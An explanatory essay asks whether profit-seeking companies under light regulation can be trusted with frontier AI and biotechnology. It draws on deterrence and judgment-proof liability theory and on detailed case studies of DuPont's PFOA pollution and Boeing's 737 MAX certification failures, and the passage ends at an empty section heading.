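# Whether companies under light regulation can be trusted with advanced biotechnology and AI

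## The argument against trusting companies, and its terms

Private companies build nearly all frontier AI, the models at or near the limit of current capability, and a large part of advanced biotechnology, from engineered crops to DNA made to order. Both technologies are dual-use, meaning they can be used for harm as well as good. For example, an AI model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help someone find a poison. Under light regulation, governments set few binding safety rules in advance, so restraint depends on lawsuits, reputation and what each company chooses to do. Legal scholars and economists were debating whether that is enough long before AI.

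1. Companies that seek profit have often harmed other people when the harm paid and the rules were weak.
2. The companies that develop frontier AI and advanced biotechnology also seek profit, or depend on investors who do.
3. The rules on them are light.
4. Their technologies could do far more damage than the products in the earlier cases.

Conclusion: nobody should rely on these companies to handle the technologies safely on their own.

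The argument against trusting companies has a strong version and a weak one, and writers often switch between them. The strong version is a prediction that companies will misuse powerful technology, or at least handle it recklessly. The weak version is only that no safeguard reliably stops a company from doing so, though a given company may be careful, even admirable.

The forecast and the weak version require different evidence. Supporting the forecast requires knowing how often companies in this position do harm, and every firm that behaved well counts against it. The weak version is compatible with any number of well-behaved firms, as long as they behaved well by choice. Proof that courts, regulators or customers catch offenders early enough to make harm unprofitable would refute it. Premise 4 also matters more to the weak version, because a restraint that works nineteen times in twenty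 is little reassurance if one failure could be ruinous.

### Who has made the argument

Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer maker Sun Microsystems, gave an early version of this argument in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for Wired magazine. He observed that the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century came largely from government laboratories, while corporations were developing genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics almost alone, under financial incentives and competitive pressure. "There is no profit in publicizing the dangers," he wrote. But he worried less about companies than about self-replication and the prospect that individuals could cause mass destruction with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials. He therefore called for "relinquishment", a decision not to develop the most dangerous technologies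 at all, which goes well beyond supervising companies. In an interview reproduced by IATP, a farm and trade policy institute, he doubted that anyone could rein in such advances in the commercial world.

Katharina Pistor, a professor of comparative law at Columbia, argued in a 2024 essay for Social Europe, *Outsourcing our future to for-profit AI*, that the purpose of a profit-seeking corporation is financial return, not human progress. She wrote after California's governor vetoed a bill that would have held AI developers accountable for "critical harm", such as help with weapons of mass destruction or damage of at least $500 million. The industry had lobbied against the bill, arguing that too little was known about future damage to justify interference. Pistor noted that oil and gas companies once made the same argument about the climate, even though their own research contradicted it.

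Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley reached a similar view from inside OpenAI. They sat on the nonprofit board that governs the company until November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he returned within days. In an article for The Economist, which Business Insider covered in *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted to govern itself* (2024), they wrote that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself but had concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives." Their account of OpenAI calls for some caution because they were parties to the dispute. Their general claim is more modest. It is the weak version of the argument, which doesn't assume bad intent. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), given to a US Senate subcommittee, Toner said that even companies that try hard to do the right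 thing have a strong incentive to move fast and no clear standard for how much safety testing is sufficient. As a result, the launch date determines how much safety work some companies do.

In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future* (2025), Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, lists tobacco, asbestos, opioids, leaded gasoline, oil spills and PFAS (a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals) as harms from novel technologies that companies sold for profit. He compares business to a soccer game with a poor referee, where by the second half even the cleanest players commit fouls to survive. Strine expects AI to bring large benefits and would let companies work on it, but under strictly enforced rules. He would start with strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its AI causes even if nobody can prove it was careless.

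Strine's list shows that premise 1 is true as worded, since these things did happen. But he chose the products because they did harm, and the list doesn't show how many novel products did none. It is therefore weak evidence of how often novel products cause harm, and it doesn't prove the forecast on its own.

### What restrains a company

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are neither its owners nor its customers, such as smoke drifting over a neighbour's field. The term is narrower than what people usually mean by corporate harm. John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution, complained in reply to a poll by the Kent Clark Center, a research centre at the University of Chicago, that voluntary market transactions are not externalities. By his definition, a pay cut is not an externality, but poisoned drinking water is, because the people who drank it had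 not agreed to the harm.

A company that cares only about money has no reason to count the harm it does to others unless regulation, litigation or reputation gives it one. Regulation forbids or limits an activity in advance. Litigation makes the company pay its victims afterwards, and a damaged reputation loses it business once customers, workers and lenders learn what it did. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, a study of the chemical maker DuPont, Shapira and Zingales explain that people trust the combination because each restraint has different flaws. A private lawsuit may hold a company to account even if it has captured its regulator, and damage to the company's reputation is immediate even if the lawsuit is slow.

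Economists express the company's side of the calculation as a deterrence condition. For a firm that maximises shareholder value, harm pays when

B > π(L + R)

B is the firm's gain from the harmful course, including any money it saves by leaving out a safeguard. π is the managers' estimate of the probability that someone detects the harm and holds the firm responsible. L is the legal loss in that event, meaning damages, fines and settlements, and R is the reputational loss, meaning future business that goes elsewhere. The condition has no separate term for harm to outsiders, which matters to the firm only to the extent that it is reflected in L and R.

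A hypothetical firm saves $30 million by omitting a filter, and would lose $200 million in court and $100 million in business if caught. Its managers can expect to profit from the harm if they put the chance of being caught below 10%. If the penalty came thirty years later, the $300 million would be worth about $30 million today at an interest rate of 8%, so the firm would roughly break even despite being certain to be caught. In DuPont's case, as Shapira and Zingales reconstruct it, delay was much of the reason the harm looked profitable.

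It also weakened the other restraints. Reputation, they conclude, deters harm that is immediate, concentrated and certain, but fails against harm that is delayed, dispersed and probabilistic. By the time such harm comes to light, the managers responsible may have retired or died. Secrecy does more damage because it disables all the restraints at once. A regulator who depends on the company's own reports, a plaintiff's lawyer and a customer all lack the same facts. The reassurance that each restraint has different flaws therefore fails when only the company knows what its product does. The weak version of the argument has its best theoretical support in such cases.

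The condition describes a firm with no scruples, but real managers may refuse to cause harm even when it is profitable. That refusal is voluntary restraint, which Toner and McCauley came to doubt.

### When the damage is larger than the company

L is capped by what the firm can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) gave the standard analysis of parties who cannot pay in full for the harm for which they are held liable. A firm is judgment-proof when the harm exceeds its assets plus any liability insurance. *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* (Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan) describes damages as equal to the harm up to a cap, and equal to the cap beyond it. An uninsured firm with assets A that causes harm H pays at most the smaller of A and H.

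A hypothetical firm with $50 billion in assets whose product causes $1 trillion of harm can pay for only 5% of it, even if the firm loses everything. Victims bear the other 95%, or taxpayers do if the government steps in. This limit on the firm's losses also weakens its incentive to prevent the disaster. Suppose the disaster has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, and a safeguard costing $2 billion a year would remove that risk. The safeguard is well worth buying for society as a whole, because it prevents an expected loss of $10 billion a year. But the firm's own expected loss is only $500 million a year, even if courts always hold it liable, so buying the safeguard would leave shareholders an expected $1.5 billion a year worse off.

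Larger fines cannot close this gap because a bankrupt firm cannot pay them, and concern for reputation cannot close it because a bankrupt firm has no future business to lose. The form of liability makes some difference. Shavell showed that under strict liability, a firm takes too little care whenever its assets are less than the harm it could cause. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so the problem begins only at a lower level of assets. That would not help in the example, where the firm would still rather risk $500 million than spend $2 billion.

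Company law can widen the gap further. Strine points out that shareholders often recover more than they invested from corporations that never fully compensate society for the harm they cause, and that multinationals place risky business in subsidiaries to escape liability. He proposes that courts follow liability up the chain of ownership until they reach an entity that can pay. Insurance could also help by adding to the money available for compensation and giving insurers a reason to inspect companies. According to Fortune (2026), an insurance market for frontier AI has trouble forming because insurers have no trusted third-party basis for evaluating catastrophic risks, and most of the safety expertise is inside the AI companies.

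*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* describes an exception to the theory. Under certain conditions, a firm that could not pay for all the harm it might cause may spend too much on care, because the money comes out of assets it would lose in an accident anyway. The paper argues that this never happens when precaution reduces only the size of the harm. The usual worry that such firms take too little care therefore still applies to containment measures, which limit how far an accident spreads.

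### The case for leaving companies alone

Many defenders of light regulation argue that harm is bad for business. A firm that hurts people loses customers, staff and capital, so no official has to intervene. Richard Schmalensee of MIT, answering a Kent Clark Center poll, wrote that maximising long-run value requires a company to avoid the consequences of harming workers or communities. Wei Jiang of Emory University similarly told the centre's finance panel that shareholder value, unlike the current stock price, takes into account every group a business needs to succeed. Douglas Diamond of Chicago thought corporate reputation and shareholder governance were sufficient.

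A separate argument is that early rules can prevent useful innovation. The policy analyst Adam Thierer has defended "permissionless innovation", which means that people should be free to try new technologies by default, with restrictions added once there is a good case that they do serious harm. Rules written before anyone understands a technology may fix its early form in place, and the loss is hard to see because people don't know which drugs, for example, would otherwise have been developed. The editorial board of the Financial Times, quoted by Social Europe by way of Pistor's essay, warned that regulation could stunt an innovation with uses in diagnosis, research and productivity. Companies also benefit outsiders. In panel answers published by Chicago Booth, Lubos Pastor said that maximising shareholder value creates both positive and negative externalities, and that the net effect varies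 across firms.

Regulators also make mistakes, and the companies they oversee can gain influence over them. Toner and McCauley concede much of this. According to Business Insider, they warn that badly designed laws could burden smaller companies, protect early movers with a regulatory "moat" and encourage regulatory capture. When the US Department of Homeland Security set up an AI safety board in April 2024, its 22 members included Altman and the heads of Nvidia and Alphabet.

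These objections are serious, but some weaken the argument more than others. Reputation works best when the people harmed are customers who can see the harm, whereas an externality falls on people outside the transaction. The worry about premature rules is better founded, since safety science for AI is immature. Toner replies that the same immaturity has not stopped companies from building ever more capable systems. None of these objections resolves the judgment-proof problem, because a developer still faces only 5% of the worst loss even if the technology's expected benefits are enormous.

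Polls show that economists are divided about companies in general, but they are weak evidence about companies under light regulation with a technology that could cause a catastrophe. Shapira and Zingales cite a 2022 poll of leading financial economists that appears to support the defenders, since 47% denied that profit maximisation creates significant negative externalities and only 30% affirmed it. However, the question concerned effects on "workers and communities", and several panellists made their answer depend on the law. Gregor Matvos of Northwestern University told the Kent Clark Center that a profit-maximising company will pollute where environmental regulation is poor but not where it is effective, which is close to premise 1. When the centre put the same question to a panel of economists at US universities, 18 agreed or strongly agreed, 7 disagreed and 12 were uncertain.

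### What "unregulated" usually means

Premise 1 is about weak rules. Popular versions of the argument often claim there are no rules, which is rarely accurate. The US had a toxic substances law for most of the decades in which DuPont released the chemical PFOA. Shapira and Zingales describe how that law exempted chemicals already in use and relied on companies to report damning facts about their own products. Boeing needed federal certification for the 737 MAX, developers of engineered crops held permits for field trials, and the Clean Air Act was in force when xAI installed its gas turbines.

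These cases show what companies did under rules that had gaps or that officials enforced poorly, not what companies do without regulation. This weakens any argument that moves straight from the history to "pass a law", because there often was a law, and defenders of light regulation can fairly count its failure as evidence for their side. On balance, though, it helps the weak version of the argument. If companies could do serious harm with a statute and an agency in place, there is even less reason to trust them under a regime with less of either.

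A lightly regulated market still depends on law. Strine observes that limited liability does not exist in a state of nature; legislatures created it. Patents and trade secrets, which Pistor's essay discusses at length, are also legal protections. A government that writes no safety rules for a technology has still decided how much its developers can lose and how much of their knowledge they can keep secret or stop others from using.

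## DuPont and PFOA, pollution that paid

PFOA, which DuPont staff called C8, is a synthetic chemical that the company used to make Teflon, the non-stick coating. DuPont bought it from 3M and began using it in 1951 at Washington Works, a plant on the Ohio River in West Virginia. By 2003, the plant had released more than 1.7 million pounds of PFOA through outflow pipes, smokestacks and unmarked landfills. DuPont did not stop using PFOA until 2013.

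For about fifty years the plant's neighbours and regulators knew almost nothing about these releases. Lawsuits then forced DuPont to hand over its internal papers, and Shapira and Zingales used thousands of them to reconstruct what the company knew and what its choices were worth. They picked DuPont because it seemed an unlikely offender, being an old, respected company with a good environmental reputation. The case is evidence of how restraints fail, but they make no claim about how often companies behave this way.

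### What the company knew

In the early 1960s DuPont's chief toxicologist found that PFOA enlarged the livers of rats and rabbits. Company scientists described it in 1970 as highly toxic when inhaled, and in 1978 a company physician noted raised liver enzymes in the blood of workers at the plant. By the end of the 1970s DuPont also knew that PFOA does not break down in nature and builds up in the body, so any harm could stay hidden for decades.

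In 1981, 3M warned DuPont that PFOA had caused eye and nostril defects in unborn rats. DuPont then monitored the babies of seven pregnant employees who had worked with the chemical. It found PFOA in umbilical cord blood, and two of the seven babies had defects of the eyes and nostrils. Seven births are too few to prove that PFOA was the cause, but under DuPont's own guidelines a defect rate of one in five was alarming. DuPont moved female employees out of the PFOA unit but did not tell the authorities or people living nearby.

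In 1984 DuPont quietly sent employees to collect tap water from their own homes and from public places nearby. *C-8 Reduction & Control Programs*, an internal review (Zipfel 1987), reports that year's PFOA levels as 1.1 and 1.5 parts per billion in Lubeck, West Virginia, and 0.6 across the river in Little Hocking, Ohio. DuPont had no limit for public exposure at the time, but it later adopted one of 1 part per billion for drinking water, according to an internal strategy paper (DuPont 1992). Lubeck's water was already above that level in 1984. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) eventually set a limit of 4 parts per trillion, which is 250 times stricter than DuPont's.

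Managers also saw more reassuring summaries. In October 1983, Raines told colleagues in *C-8 Environmental Status* (1983) that there were no known medical problems from exposure. Charts for the 1984 meeting described PFOA as "not a teratogen", meaning that it does not cause birth defects, based on studies finished in 1982. The charts mentioned 3M's warning about rats but not the two babies. DuPont therefore had worse evidence about PFOA than it showed the people who had to decide.

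### The meeting of May 1984

On 22 May 1984 DuPont managers met at the company's headquarters in Wilmington, Delaware. As Shapira and Zingales set out the decision, the company had three options:

1. Stop using PFOA.
2. Keep using it and install equipment to cut emissions.
3. Keep using it without that equipment.

DuPont chose the third option and more than doubled production. According to EWG (2003), an environmental campaign group, the company's yearly PFOA releases rose from 37,000 pounds in 1984 to 86,806 pounds in 1999.

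The main record of the discussion is *C-8 Meeting Summary* (Schmid, 1984), a memo written the next day. The participants agreed that the company's image and legal liability would decide the matter. They assumed that DuPont was already liable for the past 32 years, so they asked how much more liability it would incur by doing nothing. Schmid expected the legal and medical departments to demand total elimination and the product group to reply that the business could not afford it. None of the options was economically attractive to the unit that made Teflon fine powder, although the costs were small for DuPont as a whole.

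The memo contains no formal decision. Schmid predicted that DuPont would eventually eliminate its plants' emissions in a way "yet to be developed" that did not penalise the business. A set of charts from June, DuPont (1984), still listed incineration and scrubbing among the projects to pursue. "Without abatement" therefore describes what DuPont did over the following years, not a formal decision made in May.

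DuPont did little to reduce the pollution. In 1984 it had planned to replace PFOA entirely in one of its Teflon processes by 1985. Zipfel reported that the replacement had reached 15% by June 1987, and that the company was aiming for only 30% by 1990. DuPont had respectable reasons for caution, since the substitute harmed product quality and the company expected it to build up in blood too. But those at the meeting agreed that business needs should drive the programme. A scrubber for the dryers was due in 1989, and DuPont had approved a project to remove ponds that contaminated Lubeck's groundwater. Total releases, including off-site disposal, had risen from 50,100 pounds in 1983 to 51,900 in 1986.

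### What the choice was worth

Shapira and Zingales discount all later gains and costs to their value in 1984. They report that managers thought replacing PFOA would put $100 million to $200 million a year in profit at risk. Over the years DuPont kept using the chemical, those profits had a 1984 value of between $760 million and $1.5 billion.

Their estimate of the health cost covers only the 70,000 people in the six nearest water districts and six diseases that an independent panel of scientists had linked to PFOA. They estimate, for example, 21 extra cases of kidney cancer a year. Adding medical costs and valuing each life lost at $3.6 million, they reach a total of $369 million, which leaves out environmental damage and the suffering of people who survived.

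An incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, or $18.8 million in total in 1984 value. DuPont's engineers estimated this at about 15 cents per pound of product. The incinerator was the best choice for society because it would have kept Teflon on the market and cost about a twentieth as much as the harm from the pollution.

DuPont's shareholders faced a different sum. They would not pay for the illnesses, only for whatever penalties followed. In 2005 DuPont settled a class action over drinking water for $107 million, agreed to finance a health study and medical monitoring worth about $350 million, and settled with EPA for $16.5 million. That makes about $474 million. In 2017 it paid $671 million to settle some 3,500 personal injury lawsuits. Discounted at 9.8% a year, the short-term interest rate on US government debt in 1984, these payments shrink as follows:

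$474 million ÷ 1.098²¹ ≈ $67 million

$671 million ÷ 1.098³³ ≈ $31 million

Together they come to about $100 million. In the deterrence condition, the gain from leaving out the incinerator was $18.8 million and the loss if caught was $100 million, so the two balance when the probability of paying is 18.8 ÷ 100, or about 19%. Managers who cared only about shareholders and foresaw every penalty exactly would still have left out the incinerator if they thought the probability was lower than that.

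This claim depends on the chance that DuPont would avoid the penalties. DuPont did have to pay them, so the incinerator would have been cheaper, provided that it had prevented the penalties. But shareholders still did better from continued use of PFOA than they would have if DuPont had stopped, because profits of at least $760 million outweigh penalties of $100 million even if the penalties are certain.

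### The effect of delay

The penalties totalled about $1.14 billion, some sixty times the cost of the incinerator, but they were worth far less in 1984 because they came 21 and 33 years after the decision. If the same payments had been due in 1994, they would have been worth about $449 million in 1984, and the break-even probability would have fallen to about 4%.

| Penalties | Amount paid | Value in 1984 | Break-even probability |
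|---|---|---|---|
| Actual dates, 2005 and 2017 | $1.14 billion | about $100 million | about 19% |
| All due in 1994 | $1.14 billion | about $449 million | about 4% |
| All due in 1994, less inflation of 4.2% a year | $562 million | about $221 million | about 8.5% |
| Actual dates, every payment doubled | $2.3 billion | about $200 million | about 9% |

Some of the gain from earlier payment is inflation, because a dollar bought more in 1994 than in 2017. The third row removes this effect by using the inflation rate Americans expected in 1984. Even then, collecting the money in 1994 would have deterred DuPont slightly more than collecting twice as much on the actual dates, so delay did more than the size of the penalty to make pollution profitable. Courts and regulators would have had to collect more than $5 billion on the actual dates to match the second row.

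### Why nobody stopped it sooner

DuPont caused much of the delay. In 1991 its scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure further, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued." An in-house lawyer ran workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about PFOA. In 1994 DuPont numbered the copies of a memo to executives on PFOA's effects, then collected them for shredding. Under the strategy paper of about 1992, management would decide what the public learned, with advice from the legal and public affairs departments.

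People cannot sue over a chemical they have never heard of. The first lawsuit came from the Tennants, a farming family whose cattle died after drinking from a creek beside a DuPont landfill. Their lawyer, Robert Bilott, normally defended chemical companies. He found a passing reference to PFOA in tens of thousands of pages of documents. Most plaintiffs would have taken a larger settlement in exchange for silence, but Bilott sent the documents to EPA in March 2001, nearly twenty years after DuPont had tested the babies.

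EPA had known almost as little as the neighbours. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which DuPont had helped to shape, exempted existing chemicals, so EPA could demand tests of PFOA only if it had evidence of a substantial risk, and that evidence was in DuPont's files. The law required companies to report such evidence at once, but each company decided for itself whether a risk was "substantial", and answering honestly meant giving up a profitable product. When EPA offered a partial amnesty in 1991, companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined.

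The penalty for staying silent was also weak. *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order* (Nakayama 2005) explained why EPA settled its case against DuPont. The legal maximum for withholding the 1981 data for nearly twenty years was $183.8 million. But a judge might have counted only the last five years, cutting the maximum to $16.6 million, or might have ruled that EPA had sued too late to collect anything. The tap water charge was even weaker, because the terms of the 1991 amnesty were unclear enough for DuPont to claim it was covered. EPA accepted a penalty of $10.25 million, the largest it had ever obtained without going to court, and $6.25 million of spending on research and school chemistry projects. Delay helped DuPont both by weakening EPA's claim and by reducing the value of the whole package, which was worth about $2.3 million in 1984 terms.

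Concern for reputation could not do much to restrain DuPont while the facts were secret, and individuals' reputations suffered little afterwards. Shapira and Zingales traced the 29 people who sat on DuPont's board in 1984. By 2003, when national newspapers took up the story, 19 had died or retired, and the coverage did not link the other ten to PFOA. DuPont was the largest employer near the plant and a major advertiser there. Fellow churchgoers shunned the Tennants for complaining, and local journalists would not take up the story. In 2003 a consulting firm, the Weinberg Group, offered DuPont a plan to sponsor favourable papers and hire leading scientists, partly so that plaintiffs could not use them as experts.

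The existing restraints did eventually work together, but only after one lawyer, Bilott, got access to DuPont's files. The documents he obtained gave newspapers something they could safely print, press coverage drew in EPA, and both brought forward more victims. The class action also paid for blood tests and interviews with some 65,000 people, without which nobody could have established the links to disease.

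### How well the calculation stands up

The weakest step in the argument is the estimated chance of punishment. Shapira and Zingales concede that they cannot show what chance the executives had in mind. They argue that it must have been below 19%, because DuPont's punishment depended on four unlikely events: a lawyer with Bilott's background took the case, DuPont's own lawyer wrote candid emails without realising that the plaintiffs could obtain them, West Virginia's highest court had just allowed people to sue for the cost of medical monitoring, and the plaintiffs' lawyers spent settlement money on a vast health study. If each event had a one-in-two chance and they were independent, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

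That is the chance of punishment by one particular route, and it leaves out all others, such as a leak by an employee, a disclosure by 3M or a different lawsuit. Some of the four events also increased the penalties rather than the chance of detection. The June 1984 charts listed lawsuits and bad press as risks, so managers had thought of them. A perceived chance below 19% is plausible for a time when EPA was so poorly informed, but the documents do not establish it.

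They also don't show that anyone made the calculation. Schmid recorded a "consensus" that PFOA was not a health hazard at low levels of long-term exposure. Shapira and Zingales reply that the memo omitted key findings, but they describe the executives as uncertain about the extent of the harm, not intent on causing it. The remark about the fine powder business suggests a more ordinary explanation, that a unit was protecting its own budget from a cost DuPont as a whole could easily have borne. Both explanations reflect badly on the company, since the water was contaminated either way. Higher penalties would do less to prevent a convenient failure to investigate than an unscrupulous calculation, because they give managers more reason not to find out about the harm.

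The numbers have problems too. To discount the profits, Shapira and Zingales say they added an 8% risk premium to the 9.8% interest rate, but they give the total as 17.1% instead of 17.8%. Correcting this lowers the value of the profits by about 5%. It does not change the 19% break-even probability, because DuPont would have kept the profits with or without an incinerator. An appendix gives the ten-year interest rate in May 1984 as 13.5%, which is arguably a better match for penalties decades away than the short-term rate of 9.8%. At 13.5%, the present value of the penalties falls to about $44 million and that of the incinerator to about $12 million, and the break-even probability rises to about 27%.

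A more serious problem is that the incinerator would have treated only the exhaust from the fine powder dryers. Schmid's charts show 16,000 pounds a year going into the air, 16,000 into the water and 5,000 into products, so even eliminating the air emissions would have cut the total by about 43%. If harm and penalties fell by the same proportion, the incinerator would have saved society about $160 million, still far more than it cost. But it would have saved DuPont only about $43 million in penalties, which raises the break-even probability to about 44%. Scrubbing the exhaust and recovering the PFOA instead would have cost roughly $50 million at the same discount rate, unless DuPont could reuse what it recovered. These corrections make leaving out the equipment look more profitable.

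Leaving out reputation, by contrast, makes polluting look more profitable. Shapira and Zingales set the reputational loss at zero in their main calculation, on the grounds that companies seldom suffer much for harming outsiders. If managers had expected to lose another $100 million in business, measured in 1984 value, the break-even probability would have halved.

Even with these caveats, cutting the emissions was worth far more to the public than it cost, and delay removed most of the penalty's deterrent effect when DuPont was deciding what to do. The 19% figure is rough and could reasonably be half or twice as large. It is possible but unproven that DuPont's executives knowingly risked other people's health for profit.

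### What the successor companies have paid

In 2015 DuPont moved the Teflon business into a new company, Chemours, along with much of the liability. The Intercept's *DuPont May Dodge Toxic Lawsuits by Pulling a Disappearing Act* (2016) reported that Chemours warned investors that DuPont's promise to cover part of the cost might not be enough. A third company, Corteva, took over the agriculture division after a merger. In 2021 the three companies agreed to share old liabilities for PFAS, the chemical family that includes PFOA, and settled about 95 more Ohio cases for $83 million, according to Claims Journal's *DuPont, Chemours Reach Agreement Over ‘Forever Chemicals’* (2021).

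DuPont, Chemours and Corteva later agreed to larger settlements, including $1.185 billion for public water systems, half of it from Chemours (ASDWA, *Dupont, Chemours, and Corteva Agree to Pay Nearly $1.2 Billion*, 2023). In 2025 they agreed to pay New Jersey $875 million over 25 years, or about $500 million in present value, according to Claims Journal's *Chemours, Dupont, Corteva Settle New Jersey PFAS Claims for $875M* (2025). A 2026 settlement with North Carolina came to $455 million over 15 years, or about $355 million in present value, according to ChemXplore's *DuPont, Chemours and Corteva settle PFAS claims tied to Fayetteville Works*.

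In June 2026 Chemours also agreed to a $450 million package with the federal government, a mix of penalties and relief programmes in three states (Fortune, *US says chemical maker Chemours will pay $450M to settle forever chemicals*, 2026). Only $22.5 million of it is a penalty for illegal discharges (Willson, *Trump admin reaches settlement with major PFAS maker*, 2026). The Justice Department said the agreement leaves DuPont's own liability unresolved.

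These agreements add about $3 billion to the bill, but only about $60 million when discounted to 1984 in the same way, using the present values for New Jersey and North Carolina. That brings the discounted penalties to $160 million and lowers the break-even probability from 19% to about 12%. Fortune puts the New Jersey figure higher, at up to $2 billion, and counting all of that as paid in 2026 would lower the break-even to about 10%. Both results overstate the change, because much of the money concerns other sites, other PFAS or Chemours's own conduct since 2015. In August 2025 a federal judge ordered Chemours to stop unlawful discharges from Washington Works itself, where the company had been exceeding its permit limits for more than five years.

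## Boeing's 737 MAX and a manufacturer that checked its own work

DuPont contaminated the water of people who had no dealings with it, and it paid so late that the pollution may well have been profitable. Boeing's 737 MAX is harder to explain by such incentives. Two of the airliners crashed within five months, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The harm fell on the airlines that were Boeing's own customers and on their passengers. Boeing could not deliver its most important product for most of the next two years, and it lost far more than the missing precautions would have cost.

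The fullest account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that drew on about 600,000 pages of records. It is a political document that harshly criticizes Boeing, but its most important claims rest on the company's own emails and test records.

### From new engines to hidden software

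Around 2011 Boeing was under pressure from Airbus's A320neo, a version of the competing A320 with engines that burned less fuel. Boeing could design a new plane or put new engines on the 737, which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had first certified in 1967. Richard Aboulafia, an industry analyst, estimated that a new plane would cost about $10 billion and new engines $3 billion, and Boeing chose to put new engines on the 737.

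An updated 737 also appealed to airlines because pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, with no time in a flight simulator, if the FAA judged it similar enough to the previous model. Boeing made the short course a design objective and advertised it two years before the FAA decided. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training.

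The new engines were larger and sat in a different position on the wing, which made the plane less stable in certain manoeuvres. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down without any command from the pilots. MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The plane had two sensors to measure that angle, but MCAS relied on only one.

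Boeing assumed that pilots would quickly notice and correct a false activation, so it rated such a failure as "major" rather than catastrophic. That rating allowed it to rely on a single sensor, because US rules do not allow a single fault to cause a catastrophe. Indonesia's accident investigators, quoted in AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, concluded that the assumption was incorrect and did not support the rating.

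Boeing had evidence that pilots might respond too slowly to a false activation of MCAS. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumed a response within four seconds, according to the House committee, or three, according to the Indonesian investigators. At least six internal Boeing documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018. In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power over the stabiliser at low speeds, to meet a certification requirement on stalling, but did not redo its analysis of what would happen if a sensor failed.

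Pilots did not know about MCAS because Boeing had played it down. According to notes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function could mean "a greater certification and training impact". Staff agreed to describe it as an addition to an existing system. Within hours of the 2016 redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who approved the request did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign and the request.

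Boeing argued that pilots did not need to know the cause, because an existing procedure, flipping two switches to cut power to the stabiliser, would stop the movement whatever had started it. The procedure would stop it, but the crew had to recognise the problem in seconds, amid other alarms, while a system they had never heard of kept repeating its command.

### The two crashes

The day before the first crash, a Lion Air mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor that gave false readings. MCAS forced the nose down on the next flight, and the crew recovered only because a third pilot in the cockpit told them to use the switches. The captain did not record this in the maintenance log. On 29 October 2018, another crew flew the same plane out of Jakarta as flight 610. MCAS activated more than 20 times, and the plane hit the sea after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

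According to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), the Indonesian report criticised the design and certification of MCAS but also blamed the airline's maintenance, its pilots and the Florida firm that supplied the sensor. Boeing had made the sensor fault harder to spot, because the alert for disagreement between the two sensors did not work on more than 80% of MAX planes. Boeing had known about the defective alert since August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, but told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the crash. The manual it gave Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked.

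In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing revised the software. In January 2019 Boeing still maintained that MCAS did not affect flight safety, and proposed that pilots need only read printed material about it. On 10 March a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the plane crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did so on 13 March.

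### What the regulator delegated, and what it never heard

In the US, the FAA certifies an airliner's design and the airworthiness of each finished plane. Under delegated certification, it lets the manufacturer's staff do much of the checking on its behalf. At Boeing, these staff were called authorised representatives. Boeing paid them, and they had FAA permission to judge whether the company's systems complied with FAA rules. The FAA set the standards, chose which tasks to delegate and supervised the work. The FAA's own Aircraft Evaluation Group decided how much training MAX pilots needed.

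The House committee documented four instances in which authorised representatives failed to represent the FAA's interests. In 2013, one representative agreed to the plan to play down MCAS. At least four representatives knew about the ten-second test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In 2016, a representative questioned how pilots would cope with repeated activations and faulty sensor data, but colleagues discounted his concerns and he did not pass them on. Another knew about the broken alert. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who replied perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

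Boeing's silence did not always break the rules. The company had no duty to share the ten-second result, and the FAA's draft review of February 2019 found that it had complied with the agency's regulations. The agency had other weaknesses. Its offices did not share what they knew about MCAS, and its managers had overruled its engineers about lightning protection on an earlier Boeing plane, the 787.

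Delegation was only part of the problem. The US Department of Justice's *Boeing Charged with 737 Max Fraud Conspiracy* (2021) concerned a decision on training that the FAA had never delegated. The FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group made that decision itself, but it relied on facts that only Boeing had. The Star's *U.S. Justice Department fines Boeing 2.5 bln USD for coverup* (2021) quotes a senior prosecutor as saying that Boeing's employees "chose the path of profit over candor". EPA had also depended on DuPont for facts, without delegating anything to it.

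### The saving and the loss

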